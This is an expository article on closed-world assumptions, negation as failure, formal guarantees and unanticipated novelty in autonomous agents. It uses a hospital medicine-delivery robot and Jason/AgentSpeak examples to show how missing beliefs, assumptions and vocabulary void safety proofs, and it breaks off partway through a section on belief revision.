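# Closed-world assumptions and unanticipated novelty in autonomous agents

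## What an agent's model leaves out

An autonomous agent is a program or program-controlled machine that chooses its actions without a person directing each one. Planetary rovers, warehouse robots and driverless cars are examples. To choose well, an agent needs a model of which things exist around it, what properties they can have, what the agent can do and what its actions cause. Designers write much of that model in advance and can include only what they think of, so the agent needs some policy, stated or not, for whatever the model leaves out.

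The closed-world assumption is a common rule that whatever an agent does not know and cannot derive is false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defined it for databases, where it is natural. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight does not connect them. The airline runs the flights, so it knows which cities they connect. An agent that moves around a building seldom knows this much about its surroundings, because people shift furniture, open new rooms and spill things without informing it. Researchers call a situation that violates an assumption in an agent's model a novelty, even if nobody wrote the assumption down.

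### A robot that delivers medicines

Suppose a hospital robot takes medicines from the pharmacy to three wards. Here are some of its beliefs, one of its plans and one action description, in a simplified notation where capitalised words are variables.

```
Beliefs   at(pharmacy)
          carrying(insulin)
          links(north, pharmacy, ward_3)
          links(south, pharmacy, ward_3)
          blocked(south)

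Plan      trigger: new goal delivered(Item, Ward)
          guard:   carrying(Item), at(Place),
                   links(Corridor, Place, Ward), not blocked(Corridor)
          body:    drive(Corridor, Place, Ward), hand_over(Item, Ward)

Action    drive(Corridor, From, To)
          needs:   at(From), links(Corridor, From, To), not blocked(Corridor)
          result:  at(To), and no longer at(From)
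```

This robot is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes such an agent's beliefs as what it knows about itself and its environment, its desires as its long-term goals, and its intentions as the goals it is currently pursuing. Software turns sensor readings into logical statements, so a laser scan of a trolley standing across the south corridor becomes the single belief blocked(south). These statements, and any rules for deriving more, make up the belief base. The agent's beliefs can be incomplete or wrong.

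A programmer wrote the plan before the robot left the pharmacy. The plan has three parts: a trigger that makes it relevant, a guard that must hold before the robot may adopt it, and a body of steps to carry out. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) uses this pattern.

The action description is part of a planning domain, which describes object types, properties and actions. A program called a planner uses this domain to build its own plans. It searches for a sequence of actions in which the conditions required for each action hold when it is taken, and the last action achieves the goal. If the insulin were still on a pharmacy shelf, a planner with a suitable "pick up" action would put that action before the drive, even if nobody had written a plan for that case.

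### How absence becomes falsehood

The robot now has the goal of delivering the insulin to ward 3. The guard requires a corridor that is not blocked. The south corridor fails because blocked(south) is in the belief base. There is no entry blocked(north), so the guard holds for the north corridor and the robot takes it. The robot had no report that the north corridor was clear and inferred this from the missing entry.

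Reiter's definition makes the step exact. A ground atom is a property or relation applied to named things, with no variables left in it, such as blocked(north). Take a knowledge base KB and every ground atom that its vocabulary and names allow, and add the negation of each one that KB does not entail:

CWA(KB) = KB ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom that KB does not entail}

Under the closed-world assumption, an agent treats any fact it cannot prove as false. One of Reiter's examples has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four facts: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If the agent is asked who does not teach B, it answers c and d. Under the open-world assumption, a fact the agent does not know may be true or false, so the same database gives no answer because it contains no facts about who does not teach B. Someone would have to add all eight negative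 facts for the agent to answer every question of this kind.

Reiter himself pointed out a flaw in the definition. Suppose the robot has no entry about the south corridor, and a nurse reports that one of the two corridors is blocked, without saying which. The belief base now contains "blocked(north) or blocked(south)". It entails neither blocked(north) nor blocked(south), so the rule adds both "not blocked(north)" and "not blocked(south)". The three statements together are contradictory, although the nurse's message was sensible.

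Reiter proved that a consistent knowledge base never produces this contradiction if it consists of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one un-negated atom. Plain facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" are Horn clauses, but the nurse's message is not. A robot that stores only such facts and rules therefore avoids the contradiction, but it cannot represent what the nurse told it.

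Writing out all the negations is impractical for any sizeable knowledge base, so programs use the procedure from *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978), which infers "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. To test "not blocked(north)", the robot tries to prove blocked(north), finds no fact or rule that would prove it, and concludes that north is not blocked. The procedure is a little weaker than Reiter's definition. Suppose the only rules about access are "ward 3 is reachable if ward 4 is" and "ward 4 is reachable if ward 3 is". The knowledge base doesn't entail that either ward is reachable, so Reiter's rule makes both claims false. A simple proof search loops forever without failing, so negation as failure gives no answer.

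Clark also worked out what the procedure tacitly assumes. Every negative conclusion it draws follows from a completed database, in which every "if" has become "if and only if". The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains the construction. In the robot's database, blocked(south) says only that the south corridor is blocked. Completion turns this into "a corridor is blocked if and only if it is the south corridor", which adds the robot's own assumption that no other corridor is blocked.

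New facts can overturn such conclusions. If the robot learns blocked(north), "not blocked(north)" no longer follows. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic. It is useful, but only when the robot receives the new fact. An open-world robot would instead treat whether the north corridor is blocked as unknown until it had looked or held an explicit statement that the corridor was clear. Agent languages with strong negation allow such statements.

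### Facts, objects and vocabulary

Critics of closed worlds often conflate three assumptions that can fail separately, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

Reiter defined the closed-world assumption, under which an agent's list of facts includes every true one. The assumption fails for a hospital robot delivering insulin when a porter leaves a bed in the north corridor. The robot can represent the corridor being blocked, but that fact is not on its list, so it assumes the corridor is clear. It drives up to the bed and stops, which delays the insulin.

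A different assumption is that the list includes every object. In a later abstract, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) distinguished this assumption from the closed-world assumption and called it domain closure. It holds that the individuals in the database are all and only the individuals that exist. (He also listed a unique-name assumption, that different names stand for different things, which fails if "ward 3" and "cardiology" are the same place.) Suppose the robot has a rule that its round is finished when no ward is still waiting for a delivery. On Monday the hospital opens an overflow ward that isn't on the robot's list. The robot serves its three listed wards, finds none waiting and returns to its charger, so the new ward gets nothing. Every belief the robot holds about the three listed wards is correct. Marking undelivered wards as "unknown" instead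 of "false" would not help, because the robot never checks whether the fourth ward is waiting.

Another assumption is that the vocabulary covers everything that matters. A cleaner mops the north corridor, which is on the list and is indeed not blocked. The robot's wheels slip on the wet floor, and it slides into a door frame. The model could express the bed but had ruled it out, whereas it has no term for a wet floor. The mistake is in the action description, where driving down an unblocked corridor always ends at the other side. Reiter's rule is not at fault, because it adds negations only of atoms that the vocabulary can form. "wet(north)" is not one of them, so the belief base contains neither that statement nor its denial.

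Adding "wet" to the vocabulary and "not wet" to the drive action's requirements would repair this gap, but such repairs have no natural end. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, explained why around 1980 in *Circumscription*, using an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Someone who hears the puzzle proposes walking to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. Shown the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak or lack oars, and once those objections are settled, that a sea monster may swallow it. The puzzle's wording excludes none of this. McCarthy called this difficulty the qualification problem. A rule that tried to list every condition for using a rowboat would be almost impossible to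 apply, and people could still think of more conditions.

His own proposal was to state that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and then to conjecture that the only things preventing it are those that the known facts require. He called this kind of conjecture circumscription. For the hospital robot, the rule would be that the drive action succeeds unless something prevents it, and the robot's vocabulary would include a term for that "something". The model could then allow for obstacles that nobody had named, but the robot would still have no way to recognise a wet floor.

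A designer could use probabilities instead, for example by giving blocked(north) a 2 percent chance. McCarthy objected that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they define the possibilities to which probabilities could be assigned. His objection seems right for missing vocabulary, but less so for missing facts. A probability can make an agent less certain of a wrong belief about a bed, but the agent cannot assign a probability to "wet" because its vocabulary lacks that term.

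### What a proof about an agent covers

Engineers who want more assurance than testing gives can turn to formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to establish that a system has a stated property. A common form for agents is model checking, in which a program checks the property on every possible run of the system or of a model of it. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of checking that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. Their example tool, Agent Java PathFinder, checks the code that the agent will actually run.

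That property concerns only what the robot believes. Dennis and colleagues verified a simulated rescue robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person under rubble. The robot may leave once it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. It believes the area is empty if there is no square that it does not believe is empty, which is a closed-world rule of the same form as the hospital robot's rule for ending its round. Each time the robot looked, the checker considered both possible sensor reports, that it saw a human and that it did not. The verification proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

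The paper states explicitly that this guarantee covers the robot's decisions, not their effects in the world. Proving that the robot would find the person required the further assumptions that its sensors were accurate, its motors worked and the person stayed still. If the person can move, the proof fails because the two may never be in the same square at the same time.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states the general principle that a property of a model also holds in reality if the assumptions linking the model to the real system and its environment hold. If an assumption fails, the proof is still valid, but only for the model. Li et al. extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on systems that join software to physical machinery, and found that the papers often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception.

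One could prove that the hospital robot never starts down a corridor it believes to be blocked. That property would still hold on the morning the bed was in the corridor, because the robot would drive towards the bed without believing the corridor was blocked.

### Why designers close the world anyway

The closed-world assumption is still defensible, partly because it limits the number of states an agent must consider. McCarthy's *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978) points out that if a state is just the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 potential states, and the simplest search program quickly finds a solution. If the hospital robot's model covers four places, one box that is either at one of them or on the robot, and two corridors that may each be blocked, it has 4 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 80 states. Each additional yes-or-no property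 doubles that number, so twenty more bring it to about 84 million.

The closed-world assumption also makes inference easier. Reiter showed that, if a knowledge base stays consistent under the assumption, a program can answer a query by looking up simple facts and combining the resulting lists, without constructing all the negations. To find who does not teach B, it takes the list of teachers and removes those who teach B. The answers are also definite. An open-world database may have to answer that a person is in one city or the other, which is accurate but hard to use for a robot that must choose which way to go.

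Exhaustive checking depends even more directly on a closed world. Dennis and colleagues verified that a robot that never sees the human will eventually believe it has visited every square. Here "every square" was shorthand for nine statements, one per square. If the list of squares were open-ended, they could not write this out as a finite statement for their checker. The checker also works only if the number of different states in a run is finite.

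An agent that makes no closed-world assumptions cannot act, and this problem is harder to solve with faster computers and better logic than many of the others. A robot that had to prove the north corridor free of every possible obstacle would never leave the pharmacy, and the patient would not get the insulin. McCarthy accepted that people and programs must jump to such conclusions, and asked only how firmly they should hold them. In a puzzle, he wrote, one can infer that there is no bridge, but someone who met the six travellers at a real river would treat this as a conjecture. A program whose plan depends on such a conjecture can carry out the plan at once or first look for facts that would change it.

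## Two ways novelty voids a guarantee

Most guarantees about agents have the form "if A, then P", where A is an assumption about the environment and P is a property of the agent and its environment together. For the hospital robot, A might be that nobody in the corridors moves faster than 2 metres per second, and P that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. When A is false, the implication is still true, but P may be true or false.

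Li and colleagues put the step from proof to reality in one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies". An engineer can establish at a desk that the model m, with any data x used in the design, satisfies the guarantee Ĝ (the left-hand bracket). The hospital wants the real robot w, in its real environment e, to satisfy the matching guarantee G (the right-hand side). A connects the two and concerns w, e, m and x together, written as u. A must therefore include that the model describes the robot correctly, as well as how people behave in corridors. Engineers may leave the part about the model unwritten.

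### A runner and a wet floor

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a guarantee of this kind. Obstacles may move in any way at all, provided that they move continuously and no faster than a known speed V. The property, called passive safety, is that the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot itself is moving. The proof shows that a moving robot's distance to every obstacle always exceeds

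v²/2b + V·v/b

where v is the robot's speed and b the deceleration its brakes produce. The term v²/2b is the robot's stopping distance. Stopping takes v/b seconds, and V·v/b is how far an obstacle can come in that time. (The controller keeps a further margin for its own reaction time.)

Suppose the hospital robot drives at 1 metre per second, its brakes take 1 metre per second off its speed every second, and V is 2 metres per second, a very brisk walk. The robot needs more than 2.5 metres to stop in time, because it travels 0.5 metres while braking and a person approaching at speed V covers 2 metres. A porter answering an emergency call comes round a corner 3 metres away, running straight at the robot at 4 metres per second. The robot brakes at once and needs 1 second to stop, but the porter reaches it after 0.64 seconds, while the robot is still moving at 0.36 metres per second. The proof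 contains no error, but P has failed because A was false.

The running porter is an assumption-breaking novelty. The model has a term for the speed of obstacles, but its designers had ruled out values above 2. Because the term exists, the robot can test the assumption as it drives. Mitsch and colleagues derive a monitor from their model that checks, among other conditions, that an obstacle's measured speed is at most V. If this condition fails, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. If its scanner had picked up the porter 10 metres away, the robot would have had time, since 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 metres is enough even for a runner at that speed.

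This checking has to happen once the robot is at work. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that nobody can settle whether assumptions about an environment hold until the environment is fixed. One runtime monitor, in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024), returns the particular assumptions that an observation violates. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds an "out-of-model" verdict for observations that fit no course of events the assumption allows.

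The model has no term for grip and sets b to 1, but on the wet floor of the mopped corridor the brakes achieve only 0.4. A nurse reading a chart walks towards the robot at 2 metres per second, the fastest that A allows, and the robot starts braking when she is 3 metres away. On a dry floor it would stop with half a metre to spare. On the wet floor it would need a gap of 6.25 metres, so they collide after 1.08 seconds, with the robot still moving at 0.57 metres per second. The monitor compares her measured speed with V and detects no violation.

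A valid proof cannot lead from true assumptions to a false conclusion, so some assumption must have been false. The false assumption was that braking reduces the robot's speed by 1 metre per second every second. It was part of the model's equations of motion, not one of the conditions on obstacles that the monitor was testing. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) distinguishes proving that a model was built right, so that its controller is safe within it, from proving that it was the right model. The controller is still safe within the model, but the model is wrong for a wet floor.

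The wet floor is an out-of-vocabulary novelty. The robot can only describe situations in the terms it has, so it describes a wet corridor as it would a dry one, as not blocked and with one person approaching at a permitted speed. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the same error in image recognition, where a system shown a new disease or species assigns the picture to one of the classes it knows.

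A more thorough monitor could compare the robot's predicted motion with its actual motion. Mitsch and colleagues' method for building monitors allows this, because it checks whether the change from one reading to the next is consistent with the model. After 0.05 seconds of braking, the model predicts a speed of 0.95 metres per second, while the sliding robot is moving at 0.98. A good sensor might detect the difference. But if the robot calculates its speed from the turning of its wheels, locked wheels look like a successful stop. Even a prompt alarm would trigger the usual fail-safe action, which is to brake, and the robot is already braking.

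The same event can be either kind of novelty, depending on the robot's model. If the robot's only term for trouble is blocked(Corridor), the running porter is also out-of-vocabulary, because the robot has no term for speed. If a designer gives the robot a grip sensor and the assumption "grip is at least 0.8", the wet floor becomes an assumption-breaking novelty, and a monitor can detect it.

### World, observation and agent

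Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) tried to make this dependence precise in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. They separate three spaces. World space contains the possible states of the world. Observation space contains what reaches the agent after sensing and processing. It may have fewer dimensions than world space, so different world states can produce the same observation. Agent space contains the agent's internal states. A recognition function maps an observation and the agent's current internal state to a new internal state and an action. An agent may have internal states that mean "this is novel", but it need not.

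Novelty then depends on a dissimilarity function D, which measures how far apart two states are for the purposes of a task, and on a threshold δ. A world state w′ is a world novelty if it is far from everything the agent has been through:

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all world states w in the agent's experience

An observation novelty satisfies the same condition, with D measured on what the agent can observe. An agent novelty occurs when the agent puts the observation into a "novel" state or cannot match it to any state. If the agent matches it to the wrong familiar state, as happened on the wet floor, there is no agent novelty. The record of experience belongs to an outside observer and may include things the agent has forgotten, so only someone with that record can be certain that a world state is novel.

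Boult and colleagues measure harm by regret, because dissimilarity does not measure it. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. World regret is measured against the best action given the true state of the world, while observation regret is measured against the best action available to an agent with the same observations.

They tested the difference on CartPole, a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The world state includes gravity, the masses, the length of the pole and the force of a push, but the agent observes only the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. Their agent chose each push by simulating one step ahead with fixed parameters. They measured dissimilarity as prediction error, the difference between the next observation in the altered world and in the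 original one, given the same starting point and push. Changing the force of a push and adding a steady sideways force on the cart both raised this error. But the agent kept the pole up about as well as before over a wide range of pushing forces. It did worse with a sideways force, and once that force exceeded the agent's own push, the pole was bound to fall. A large prediction error is therefore poor evidence that a novelty is dangerous.

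The framework's terms apply to the hospital cases. The running porter is novel in the world and in the scanner's readings. If the robot has a speed monitor, he is also an agent novelty; otherwise he is an "ignored" novelty. The wet floor is "imperceptible" until the robot brakes, because every reading before then matches a dry floor. If nobody crosses the robot's path and it rolls gently to a stop at ward 3, the wet floor is also "managed", because it did no harm. If the nurse is in the way, there is world regret, because the best action given the true state of the floor was to drive more slowly. Observation regret is close to zero, because no agent with the same readings had any reason to slow down. Boult and colleagues call this disagreement between world regret and observation regret a "nuisance" novelty, and advise evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for them. That is reasonable for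 an evaluator, but a hospital can't set these cases aside, and I would want its safety case to include them.

Novelty in this framework is relative to the agent and the task. Wet floors aren't novel to a floor-cleaning robot that works on them every night, because they are part of its experience. For a fixed camera that counts visitors, wet and dry floors are the same state, with zero dissimilarity. Boult and colleagues warn designers to be careful about deciding in advance what matters to a task, because a novel state may affect it unpredictably. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, independent of time. That definition suits people building test environments, but whether a guarantee still holds depends on what a particular agent's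 model assumes.

Neither definition quite fits guarantees. Under Boult and colleagues' definition, a wet floor stops being a world novelty once the robot has experienced a similar one. But the robot's model may still have no term for grip, in which case its guarantee is still void whenever the floor is wet. For guarantees, it is more useful to ask whether a situation violates an assumption, written or unwritten, than whether it has happened before.

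### How an environment can change

In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) suggests where a designer can look for unwritten assumptions. He describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it, the processes that change them and the constraints on what can happen. Each of these can change. His running example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water. In a new region it may meet kelp that fouls its propellers, predators that attack it, currents that drag it off course and volcanic vents that degrade its batteries. The examples here apply his scheme to the hospital.

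| Part of the environment | A change the robot's model can express | A change that needs a new term |
|---|---|---|
| Setting: the extent of the space and the properties that vary across it | Builders wall off the north corridor | Parts of the floor become slippery |
| Structures: kinds of object, their attributes, and what other agents believe | People move faster than 2 metres per second | Some medicines must stay cold |
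| Processes: physical events, the effects of actions, and perception | Worn brakes take longer to stop the robot | Doors begin to close by themselves |
| Constraints: physical laws, goals and social norms | The insulin must go to ward 2 | Robots must give way to emergency teams |

Both kinds of novelty can occur in every row, so a designer cannot use Langley's scheme to predict which changes a monitor will catch. The scheme can still help the designer come up with useful questions. Langley lists traction on roads among the properties that vary from place to place, and a designer working through his list would have had a fair chance of thinking of the wet floor.

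Boult and colleagues object to any theory that generates novelties in this way, citing Langley's. They argue that a defined set of worlds with a list of transformations between them is itself a closed world, so the theory must be incomplete. Their own functions only test whether a given state is novel, and need no method for producing one. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the hierarchy of novelties that the US defence research agency DARPA later developed in its SAIL-ON programme. But an incomplete checklist can still help a designer find a missing assumption before the robot encounters it. Their functions can't do this, because someone must first supply the state to test.

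### Can a guarantee cover the unforeseen?

There is an argument that no proof can cover an unforeseen event. A proof needs a model, people choose the model's vocabulary in advance, and they make no provision for events they do not foresee.

One reply is to prove claims about the agent's beliefs rather than about events. Dennis and colleagues replace the property □¬bad, "at all future moments, nothing bad happens", with □B¬bad, "at all future moments, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening". They work out from the agent's program which perceptions it can receive, and a model checker then tries every combination. With ten yes-or-no perceptions, there are 1,024 combinations at each step. The proof doesn't assume which of these will occur, so neither the running porter nor a faulty scanner can void it.

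They have good reason to work this way, because a model of the whole system has to contain assumptions about the physical world, which can be so deep inside it that users, and even the modellers, don't see them. This approach also matches how people judge a human operator, who should make sound decisions on the available information but cannot promise how the world will respond.

As with the bed in the north corridor, the drawback is that the guarantee does not cover collisions. The property is also easy to satisfy. A robot with its scanner unplugged satisfies it, because the robot never comes to believe that anyone is in its way. Under the closed-world assumption, it will even believe that nobody is. Dennis and colleagues let engineers add hypotheses about the environment afterwards to derive stronger properties, but those properties are also implications, so they guarantee nothing when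 the hypotheses are false.

The other reply keeps the claim about collisions and makes A as broad as possible. Mitsch and colleagues assume nothing about what an obstacle is or what it is trying to do. Their proof covers beds, dogs, runaway wheelchairs and machines not yet invented, so long as the robot can detect them and they move continuously at no more than V. This refutes the short argument as it stands, because an unforeseen event can still satisfy A.

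A guarantee that covers faster obstacles requires the robot to drive more slowly. With acceleration and braking of 1 metre per second squared and a control cycle of 0.05 seconds, a robot 1.25 metres from the nearest obstacle may drive at up to 1.48 metres per second if obstacles never move. If they may move at 1 metre per second, its limit falls to 0.77. The same formula gives 0.45 for obstacles moving at 2 metres per second and 0.20 for a porter running at 4. In a doorway, with obstacles 0.25 metres away, one of the configurations that Mitsch and colleagues tabulate has a limit of zero. If there were no upper bound on obstacle speed, the robot would be safe only when stationary.

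When A is broad, it also supports only a modest P. Passive safety allows the robot to stop where a person cannot avoid running into it. Mitsch and colleagues prove a stronger property, that the robot leaves others room to stop, but they must assume how quickly others react and how hard they can brake. To prove that the robot can cross an intersection, they assume that the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, because it could otherwise stop there and block the robot forever. A hospital that wants a robot to deliver insulin without harming staff will need narrower assumptions than passive safety does.

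Even a very broad class has limits, which its designers define in the model's terms. The proof holds for any positive value of b, so they can cover the wet floor by setting b to 0.4, which cuts the speed limit from 0.77 metres per second to about 0.34. But they can do this only if someone has thought of grip. Software can find the broadest possible class automatically. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest assumption under which a system satisfies a property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends aiming for such an assumption, but accepting a stronger one where the system could not otherwise monitor it or people could not understand it. However, computing the weakest assumption starts from a fixed alphabet of events. If no event in the alphabet distinguishes a wet corridor from a dry one, the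 assumption admits both, even though the robot hits the nurse in the wet one.

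## Telling "false" from "unknown" in an agent's beliefs

If blocked(north) is missing from the hospital robot's beliefs, the robot acts the same whether somebody has found the corridor clear or nobody has looked. AgentSpeak and Jason give programmers a direct way to separate the two cases. AgentSpeak is a language for belief-desire-intention agents that Anand Rao presented in 1996, and Jason is an open-source interpreter for an extended version of it.

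### How Jason chooses a plan

Like the hospital robot's plan, an AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) still uses this form. Jason programmers call the guard the context. In each cycle, Jason reads the percepts (the facts the sensors report), updates the belief base, takes in messages and selects one event, such as a new goal. It collects the plans whose trigger matches the event, tests each context against the belief base and picks one plan whose context holds, by default the first in the program. It then carries out one step of a plan under way.

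In a Jason plan's context, "not p" is negation as failure, while "~p" is strong negation, which succeeds only when Jason can prove ~p from a stored belief or a rule. Williams illustrates the difference in *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* with a family tree that lists Bob's relatives but nobody called Brian. Both "not son(bob, brian)" and "not ~son(bob, brian)" succeed because the agent has no evidence either way.

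| Condition | Meaning | Base holds only p | Only ~p | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | The agent believes p | succeeds | fails | fails | succeeds |
| ~p | The agent believes p is false | fails | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| not p | The agent does not believe p | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| not p and not ~p | The agent has no belief about p | fails | fails | succeeds | fails |

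Ordinary logical negation cannot replace strong negation here. In *Strong and Explicit Negation in Non-Monotonic Reasoning and Logic Programming*, Alferes, Pereira and Przymusinski give the example of an employer who hires qualified candidates and rejects unqualified ones. In classical logic, every candidate is either qualified or not, so the two rules leave nobody to interview. With strong negation, the employer can interview candidates whose files don't establish whether they are qualified.

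### A dead camera and a question about rain

Suppose a camera looks along the north corridor, which is too narrow for the robot to pass a bed, and reports occupied(north) whenever someone is in it. The robot has this plan:

```
+!deliver(Item, Ward)
   :  at(Place) & links(Corridor, Place, Ward) & not occupied(Corridor)
   <- drive(Corridor, Place, Ward);
      hand_over(Item, Ward).
```

A porter pushes a bed into the corridor, the camera reports it, and the robot adds occupied(north) to its beliefs. Then the camera loses power, and in the next cycle the robot deletes occupied(north). Alechina, Bordini and colleagues explain in *Automating Belief Revision for AgentSpeak* that Jason's standard update assumes the percepts include every perceptible fact, and deletes beliefs that are missing from the latest list.

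A nurse asks for insulin on ward 3. The new goal matches the plan's first line, with insulin as Item and ward_3 as Ward. In the second line, at(Place) matches at(pharmacy), and the first matching link sets Corridor to north. The condition "not occupied(north)" succeeds because nothing in the belief base proves occupied(north) any more. The third line sends the robot into the corridor, where the bed still is. The power failure had the same effect on the robot as a report that the bed had left.

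Jason tests a context only when it chooses a plan. If the camera recovers while the robot is driving, the robot will believe occupied(north) but keep going, unless the programmer has written another plan that stops it in response to the new belief.

Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge (2007), in *Programming Multi-Agent Systems in AgentSpeak Using Jason*, teach a better pattern, with an agent that is about to leave home:

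```
+!leave(home)
   :  not raining & not ~raining
   <- .send(mum, askOne, raining); ...
```

The goal of leaving home triggers the plan. "not raining" succeeds if the agent cannot prove that it is raining. With only this condition in the context, the agent would treat ignorance as dry weather, which was the robot's mistake. "not ~raining" succeeds if the agent cannot prove that it is dry either. When both succeed, the agent knows nothing about the rain, and the plan's body sends a question to another agent called mum. If mum replies that it is raining, the agent adds that belief, and this context will fail the next time. But mum may have no belief about the rain either, and an agent that took her silence to mean "dry" would be making a closed-world assumption about her beliefs.

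In the slides, another plan with the same context comes before this one, and its body opens the curtains. The repeated context may be a mistake for ~raining, although opening the curtains is also a sensible way to check the weather. With the plans as printed, Jason would by default always open the curtains and never ask.

### What a designer has to decide

A designer can start by finding every "not" in the program's contexts and asking whether the agent would certainly have the belief if it were true. The answer may be yes for links(Corridor, Place, Ward), because the hospital maintains the map, but it is no for occupied(Corridor).

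Where the answer is yes, the designer can write the closure down as a rule:

```
~links(C, P, W) :- not links(C, P, W).
```

This applies the closed-world assumption only to links. Alferes and colleagues give the general form of this rule, in which an agent that disbelieves a statement may assume its strong negation. The rule has the same effect as a "not" in a context, but a reviewer can find and challenge it.

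A sensor should report what is false as well as what is true. For example, the camera would send ~occupied(north) when it can see the whole corridor and nobody is there. Jason's deletion of missing percepts then becomes useful, because if the camera fails, ~occupied(north) disappears and the corridor's status becomes unknown.

That does not help with a camera that freezes and keeps sending its last picture. Jason allows annotations on beliefs, so each report can include the time the camera took the picture, and the robot can ignore old reports. The age limit depends on how fast the fact changes. If beds enter the corridor at random, six an hour on average, the chance that one has entered since the picture is about 5 percent after 30 seconds and 39 percent after five minutes.

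The designer can also add a belief about the sensor's health, which a diagnostic program must keep renewing. The context should require "healthy(north)" instead of "not faulty(north)", because the latter also succeeds when the diagnostic program has crashed. Bordini, Hübner and Wooldridge's slides show a similar difference between two versions of a plan for a Mars rover. One lets the rover examine a rock if "not battery_charge(low)" holds, and the other requires "~battery_charge(low)". If the battery gauge breaks and reports nothing, the rover sets off under the first condition but does not move under the second.

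Finally, the agent needs a separate plan for the unknown case. In the program below, recent(T) holds if time T is less than 30 seconds ago.

```
clear(C) :- ~occupied(C)[time(T)] & recent(T) & healthy(C).

+!deliver(Item, Ward)                         // clear: go
   :  at(P) & links(C, P, Ward) & clear(C)
   <- drive(C, P, Ward); hand_over(Item, Ward).

+!deliver(Item, Ward)                         // unknown: look
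   :  at(P) & links(C, P, Ward) & not clear(C) & not occupied(C)
   <- look_along(C); !deliver(Item, Ward).

+!deliver(Item, Ward)                         // occupied: wait
   :  true
   <- .wait(10000); !deliver(Item, Ward).
```

The order of the plans matters because Jason uses the first one that fits. If the robot's own scanner is also broken, the robot will keep looking forever without settling the question, so a real program should count the attempts and call a person after a few.

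A designer who wants only caution can do without strong negation. The camera could report clear(north), and the robot could refuse to enter the corridor without that belief. "not clear(north)" then covers both an occupied corridor and an unknown one. The choice of predicate determines whether the robot treats an unknown corridor as safe to enter. Alferes and colleagues point out that the rule "guilty if not innocent" convicts everyone by default, even though guilt is the opposite of innocence. Strong negation is useful when falsehood and ignorance call for different actions. Here, the robot should wait if a bed occupies the corridor, but look along the corridor if it knows nothing about it.

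Explicit negatives also close the loophole that let a robot with an unplugged scanner satisfy a safety property. If the property is "the robot enters a corridor only if it believes the corridor is clear", that robot can satisfy it only by staying out of the corridor.

### What the distinction costs

The program above now has three plans instead of one, and the robot will sometimes delay a patient's insulin by stopping to check a corridor that turns out to be empty.

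Verification becomes harder too. If each of ten yes-or-no perceptions can also arrive as an explicit negative, a model checker must try 1,048,576 combinations at each step instead of 1,024. An engineer can cut this to 59,049 by ruling out any step in which p and ~p arrive together. But this assumes that sensors never contradict each other within a step, and two cameras watching the same corridor easily can.

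A belief base that holds both p and ~p is dangerous. Suppose the camera's lens is half covered and it sends ~occupied(north), while a nurse sends occupied(north). The robot can prove clear(north), so the first plan applies and the robot drives into the corridor. The plan for the unknown case does not apply, because the robot has two beliefs about the corridor. Alechina and colleagues reported that Jason did not check for such pairs, and programmers still had to prevent them in 2022.

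### When two beliefs conflict

Belief revision means changing a set of beliefs to take in new information without contradiction. In general this takes a lot of computation, because the program must check arbitrary formulas for consistency. Alechina and colleagues avoid this by working with AgentSpeak belief bases, which contain only atoms and strongly negated atoms, so their algorithm only has to find contradictory pairs such as occupied(north) and ~occupied(north).

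Their algorithm records why the agent holds each belief. A justification lists the beliefs from which a plan derived the new one, and a belief that came directly from a sensor or a message has a justification with an empty list. The designer assigns a quality to each justification with an empty list. All other values follow from two rules:

quality of a derived justification = the lowest preference among its supporting beliefs

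preference of a belief = the highest quality among its justifications

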